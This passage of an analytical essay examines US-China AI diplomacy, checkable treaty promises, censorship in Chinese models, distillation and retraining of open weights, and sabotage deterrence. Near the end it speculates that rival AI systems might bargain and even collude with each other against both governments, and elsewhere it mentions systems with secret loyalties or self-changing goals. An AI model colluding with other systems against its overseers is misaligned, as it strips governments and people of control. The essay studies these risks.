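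Before the November exchange, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An article by a Chinese account linked to state television, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three goals: common definitions of serious risks, rules on what each side must report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. In a Caixin article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

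Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account said AI should remain under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

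The leaders discussed AI in November. Officials had scheduled a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, but public reports up to early December don't establish whether they held or postponed it.

The Chinese and US governments also want different things from international rules. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the two countries' AI dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have a central role. China and the Netherlands have since jointly supported international governance of military AI, according to Elbalad News. But Trump said around the time of the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

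Chinese experts have their own objections to a pause like MIRI's. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several at a Hong Kong forum rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development. Gao Wen, a government adviser, said regulators should restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and leave general development alone. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

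Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. Sheehan also thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which China and the United States each make their systems safer for their own reasons and share some of what they learn. He opposes trading Chinese safety measures for access to American chips, because safety work done reluctantly is unlikely to be any good.

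### Promises that other countries could check

Some narrower promises would be much easier to check than a promise about values.

| Promise | How another country could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No extremely large training runs | Chip sales, electricity use and inspections | Small runs and retraining |
| Report serious AI incidents abroad | Compare the reports with what the victims discover | Incidents that cause no visible damage abroad |
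| Release only the model that outside testers examined | Compare fingerprints and repeat the tests | Secret loyalties and unreleased models |
| Keep a person in military decisions | Inspect equipment and watch exercises | What commanders do in a war |

The most promising treaty limit is one on very large training runs. A run of 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft export rules, would draw roughly 40 megawatts for 100 days if it used 29,000 chips and each chip, with the equipment around it, used 1.4 kilowatts. Other countries would have a fair chance of noticing a new data centre that large, though they might need inspectors to find out what it was doing. The limit would become less useful as developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing.

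Incident reports are also fairly easy to check when the damage happens abroad. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the hospital would probably find out eventually, and Washington could see whether Beijing had reported it. The consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which to share. Each would also need technical staff to handle the reports. Both governments have a reason to take part because a warning could stop an accident from looking like a deliberate attack.

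For open-weight models, anyone can compare the published file with the version that testers examined. A foreign customer could demand that a Chinese supplier allow the same check before the customer installs a model on its own computers. This would show a buyer in Kenya or Brazil how the model answers questions about China, but it wouldn't affect the models that police use in China.

A state's promise to keep people in control of weapons is hard to check because the state can easily remove a human approval step from the software. Inspectors could confirm that a missile needs a physical key, but not whether an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation was making a real decision.

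China and the United States might also agree to oppose AI systems that have secret loyalties or change their own goals. They wouldn't need to agree on which values were good, and neither government wants an army that might obey somebody else. Each could test its own systems without letting the other examine them. Neither could verify the other's results, but both would still have a strong reason to run the tests.

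Sharing the tests could make the Chinese regime more secure. Sheehan suggests that a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary, but that comparison leaves out the method's effect on who holds power. A good test for secret loyalties would make a catastrophic accident or an AI-enabled coup less likely in any country. In China, it would also help the party leadership trust AI with the jobs of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

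## Whether rival AI systems could constrain those values

Even if foreign governments can't get Beijing to sign a treaty on AI values, they and foreign companies will still have their own AI. Chinese citizens may use these systems, and Chinese developers may train models on their outputs. Foreigners may also retrain the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, and rival states may build AI strong enough to help them deter China or bargain with it.

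A rival AI system could change the learned values of the state's own AI, or only change what the state can do with them. For example, if a teacher in Chengdu asks Claude instead of DeepSeek about the 1989 protests, DeepSeek's answer stays the same, but one fewer person reads it.

| Channel | Effect on the values of the state's own AI | Effect on what the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens use foreign models | Almost none | Its censorship reaches fewer people |
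| Developers train on foreign text and answers | Possible, mainly on subjects that official tests miss | Its models become more capable |
| Foreigners retrain published weights | None | It has less influence abroad than downloads suggest |
| Rival states have comparable AI | Small, unless they agree to build a shared system | It can't dominate its rivals, but they can't easily overthrow it |

### Foreign chatbots

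China blocks ChatGPT and other Western chatbots, and American companies and officials also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic added code to Claude Code, its programming tool, to detect users in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic said it wanted to stop competitors from training on its model's answers and would remove the code. Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool from 10 July. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to withhold its most advanced models from foreign nationals, but later lifted the order for one of them.

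No reliable public figure shows how many people in China get round the block to use a foreign chatbot. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), software that disguises where a user's traffic is going. In a 2015 survey, Margaret Roberts found that only about 5% of urban residents had used a VPN. The share may be higher now, and many users want foreign shops or games rather than political news.

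Access to uncensored information may not matter much on its own. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave Beijing university students free software for getting past the firewall. Almost half never activated it, and most of the others paid little attention to foreign news. But students who received a few months of encouragement, including quizzes with small prizes, kept reading blocked news on their own and came to trust the government less. A foreign chatbot could unintentionally provide similar encouragement, since a programmer who gets a VPN to write better code can ask the same model about Tiananmen.

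Sudden blocking can also backfire. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that when China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got VPNs to keep using it, then joined other blocked sites such as Twitter. China blocked ChatGPT before most people depended on it, and so mostly avoided that reaction.

Censorship would cost Chinese AI companies money if it drove customers to foreign models. Customers inside China mostly can't switch, since every approved chatbot has to follow the same rules. Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese models perform well in many fields because most tasks have nothing to do with politics. If one request in a hundred touches a banned subject, a company choosing a chatbot for its accounts department will probably care more about price than censorship.

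Censorship hurts Chinese AI companies more abroad, where customers can choose other systems. A company could respond by selling foreigners a less censored version, as exporters in other industries adapt products to local law, but the version that Chinese officials and citizens use would stay the same. Foreign chatbots are also less independent than they might seem, because Chinese state media has influenced their answers in Chinese.

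### Foreign answers as training material

Foreign models can influence Chinese AI more directly when Chinese developers train on their answers, a practice called distillation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that Google, xAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing this against their terms of service. Staheli (2026) told a US government commission that there was growing evidence of large-scale distillation by some Chinese actors. American companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) notes that they want Washington to regulate the practice.

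DeepSeek's models do seem to pick up some traits from American models. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. V3 could have learned this without distillation, since the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers. A model that picks up another's name might also pick up some of its tendencies, such as how it weighs a patient's wishes against his family's.

The best tests of whether political values carry over have gone in the other direction, from Chinese models to American ones. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two models using 152 pairs of similar prompts, with only one prompt in each pair about China. Overall, the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship.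 For example, DeepSeek's response claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's response said evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

An earlier model appears to show the opposite. In January 2025 the Californian company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen on DeepSeek-R1's answers. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found that the model's answer about Taiwan recommended an open mind and then immediately stated that the island is part of China. However, Beijing's position may have come from Qwen rather than from DeepSeek's answers.

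The owl experiment could help explain the difference, because the preference generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights. If that result holds for politics, a model that a Chinese laboratory trains from scratch could learn programming from Claude's answers without picking up much of Claude's politics. CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. It also sells distilled models, though it doesn't make them from Chinese models.

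Even if foreign values got in, the developer could override them with further training before release. China's official tests would catch open support for multiparty elections, but would be less likely to catch a general habit of questioning authority or of explaining both sides of a workplace dispute. Foreign training material is therefore the channel most likely to change the values of the state's AI, though the change would probably be smallest on the subjects the party cares about most.

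Chinese officials take the possibility seriously. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that "data poisoning", or feeding AI manipulated data to distort its answers, threatened political and ideological security. Cotidianul's *De ce modelele de I.A. din China ar putea amenința Partidul Comunist*, a Romanian version of a New York Times analysis, reports that the ministry blamed "hostile anti-China forces" who might train models to defame the party. According to the analysis, Beijing's concern could extend to true information about protests or Xinjiang. Engineers normally use "poisoned" for data that someone has tampered with, but a censor may apply it to an accurate report that contradicts the official account.

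### What retraining removes from open weights

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity AI published one of the first retrained versions of a Chinese model. It named this version of DeepSeek-R1 "R1 1776", after the year of the Declaration of Independence. *R1dacted* (2025) describes how Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 multilingual prompts. Perplexity AI's *R1 1776* reports that the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, found it fully uncensored, and measured no loss of ability in mathematics or reasoning.

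Independent tests were less favourable. China Media Project found that Perplexity's free version handled most disputed topics with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. When asked in Chinese, it still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship, but that after compression, which lets a model run on cheaper hardware, refusals in line with party policy reappeared.

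Refusals seem easier to remove than opinions. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested versions of one American and one Chinese model that volunteers had edited to remove their refusals. Their answers to questions about Taiwan still differed depending on whether the text used traditional characters, as in Taiwan, or simplified ones, as in mainland China. Questions about other countries showed no such gap. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, has a political interest in the subject, but the comparison with other countries makes the result harder to dismiss.

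*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 can be removed, though not cleanly. A determined company can remove a lot of it, but many don't try. China Media Project found that Nvidia offered R1 to businesses with no sign that it had been retrained. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a product built on DeepSeek can inherit its restrictions without users knowing.

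None of this retraining changes the state's own AI. Perplexity edited a copy of DeepSeek's weights and left the originals unchanged. A foreign version could affect Chinese models only if Chinese developers adopted it or trained on its answers.

### Running a model privately in China

Someone in China could download a retrained model and use it at home, where no company would monitor the conversation, but their hardware would limit which models they could run. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter its weights take up about 336 gigabytes, far more than a gaming computer's graphics card can hold. A model with 32 billion parameters would take up only 16 gigabytes at the same precision and fit on a good card. Rager and colleagues' finding is a problem for these users in particular, because compressing a model to fit their hardware may bring back some of the refusals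 they wanted to avoid.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that private use of open-weight models threatens the party. The most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone seeking a large audience would still have to use Chinese platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. In Kuran's terms, a woman could use a private model to learn what happened in 1989, but she still wouldn't know how many of her neighbours would join a protest.

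### Influence abroad or control at home

Chinese AI has spread widely through open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's national model is built on Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organisation for cooperation on AI, headquartered there.

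According to Cotidianul's article, the party worries that this openness could let hackers use the models against China, that the models could get round its censorship, and that other countries might blame Beijing if a Chinese system got out of control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and better measures against loss of control. Webster considers the tension between the two unresolved.

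In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, Gao and Huang describe American warnings about Chinese open-source models as an attempt to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. By their account, Washington is trying to limit openness. But Chinese officials have also discussed limits, and a Chinese standards body has begun to draft rules on how companies release and reuse open models.

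Beijing could stop open releases, but it would lose foreign users and barely affect dissent at home. Webster thinks a serious danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, is more likely to change officials' minds. Matt Sheehan says in 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險* that Beijing would never leave models with such dangerous abilities open to the public without limits. The draft export rules of October support this view, since their outright ban covers dangerous technical abilities but not subversive answers. Webster adds that Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may expect the United States to encounter new dangers first.

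### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could stop one another from using AI to dominate the world. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state whose AI got far ahead of everyone else's might be able to overpower its rivals, or might lose control of its AI and endanger them all. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it. They also have the means, because large AI projects depend on data centres and power supplies that are hard to hide or protect. Rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, and openly attack the data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should try to get that far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang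 believe great powers already face this situation.

Rivals' threat to wreck a state's AI project would have to be very reliable to deter the state, because the prize is so large. Suppose the state would gain 100 units from dominating its rivals and lose 20 if they wrecked the project. If the rivals had a 70% chance of stopping the project in time, the state's expected gain would be 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20, or 16 units, so it would go ahead. The rivals would need a better than 83% chance to deter it.

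Critics doubt that states could do this well. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state would have to judge from outside whether a rival's training run was about to produce a dangerous system. Satellite images reveal little about research breakthroughs, and sabotage may only delay a project if its researchers and model weights survive. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the nuclear comparison in 2025 and warned that threats to attack AI projects could lead to war.

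Defenders can reply that states have acted on incomplete evidence before. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared that Saddam Hussein would build a nuclear bomb. But the example also supports the critics, because Saddam then put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety. In the same collection, Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if those beliefs are wrong, and that a victim of sabotage may struggle to prove who was responsible.

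### Why a balance of power may protect the regime

MAIM could succeed completely without changing the values of China's AI, because it threatens projects that might let one state overpower the others. A police system that finds dissidents in Chengdu or a chatbot that defends one-party rule wouldn't provoke an attack on a data centre. China could train its systems on any doctrine as long as it stayed below the level that alarmed its rivals.

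James Fearon argues in the same collection that AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because an attacker couldn't test a perfect first strike beforehand and the defender could hide weapons, use decoys or find other ways to deliver warheads. If he is right, even a country with much better AI couldn't safely invade China. Nuclear deterrence would then prevent one state from conquering the world, but it would also protect the Communist Party from foreign invasion.

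The Cold War offers a precedent. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States did not intervene, partly because it feared war with the Soviet Union. The balance of power between them did not protect the Soviet regime from its own citizens and officials, and the regime collapsed in 1991 with its nuclear weapons intact. The balance had also kept freer countries in existence, and Soviet citizens could compare their lives with those in the West.

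If foreign attack accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the illustrative regime's 3% yearly failure rate, removing that risk would raise the regime's chance of lasting 20 years from 54% to 57%. The gain would disappear if the cost of competing added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of economic collapse.

Rivals might even deliberately protect each other's regimes. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Such a cartel could reduce the risk of war, but its members would have little reason to object to how another member used AI on its own citizens, and they could shut out competitors who might object.

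### Bargaining between AI systems

Some writers on AI risk suggest that very capable systems with different values would bargain instead of fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains that war harms both sides, so there should usually be some division that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight because each hides its real strength or can't trust the other to keep a promise. AI systems might reduce both problems if they could inspect each other's code.

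Suppose a Chinese and an American system each have 100 points to divide between two issues according to how much they care about them.

| Issue | Value to the Chinese system | Value to the American system |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs China | 80 | 20 |
| Trade routes and disputed seas | 20 | 80 |

If the two systems fought and each had an even chance of getting everything, each would expect 50 points, minus its losses from the war. If the Chinese system instead got its way on China's government and the American system got its way on the sea, each would get 80. Both would therefore prefer a deal that kept the Communist Party in power. Neither system's values would change, and people in China would have no part in the decision. The result would be different if the American system cared more about China's government than about the sea, but a state's AI would probably put that state's security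 first.

A more ambitious bargain could change the systems' values. The two systems might agree to replace themselves with a shared successor that pursued a mixture of their aims, weighted by each side's strength. Each would have to verify what the other valued and what the successor would value, which inspectors can't yet do even for one model. Xi would also have to accept an AI that partly served American aims, and he would have strong reason to shut it down first. The two systems might instead make a deal with each other against both governments, which would threaten the party as well as Washington. This is speculation, because no state has a system that could negotiate on its behalf.

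### Rivalry as a reason for tighter control

Competition with the United States is already affecting how Beijing controls AI. The Straits Times reports that concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, has strengthened China's efforts to protect its own technology, including through tighter rules on foreign investment. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to go further, perhaps by hiding its data centres, watching its researchers more closely and treating contact with foreigners as suspicious. These measures could make an attack harder, but they would also give the security services more power, which could make a coup easier.

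Rulers can also exaggerate a foreign threat to defeat domestic opponents. After Britain broke off relations with the Soviet Union in 1927, Stalin used talk of war to accuse Leon Trotsky and his allies of dividing the country. The party expelled Trotsky that November. China's rulers could similarly accuse an ordinary critic of AI surveillance of helping Washington.

But rivalry can push a government towards reform if its leaders believe that control is making them fall behind. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese leaders loosened control of AI when they felt weak, which supports this. However, the finding mostly concerns rules on companies, and Beijing can approve chatbots faster while still stopping their designers from travelling. In the 1980s, fear of falling behind the West helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to loosen censorship and reform the economy, and the Soviet regime didn't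 survive his reforms. Xi has told party officials that the Soviet Union fell because its leaders' ideals and convictions wavered, so he is unlikely to follow Gorbachev's example in response to better American AI.
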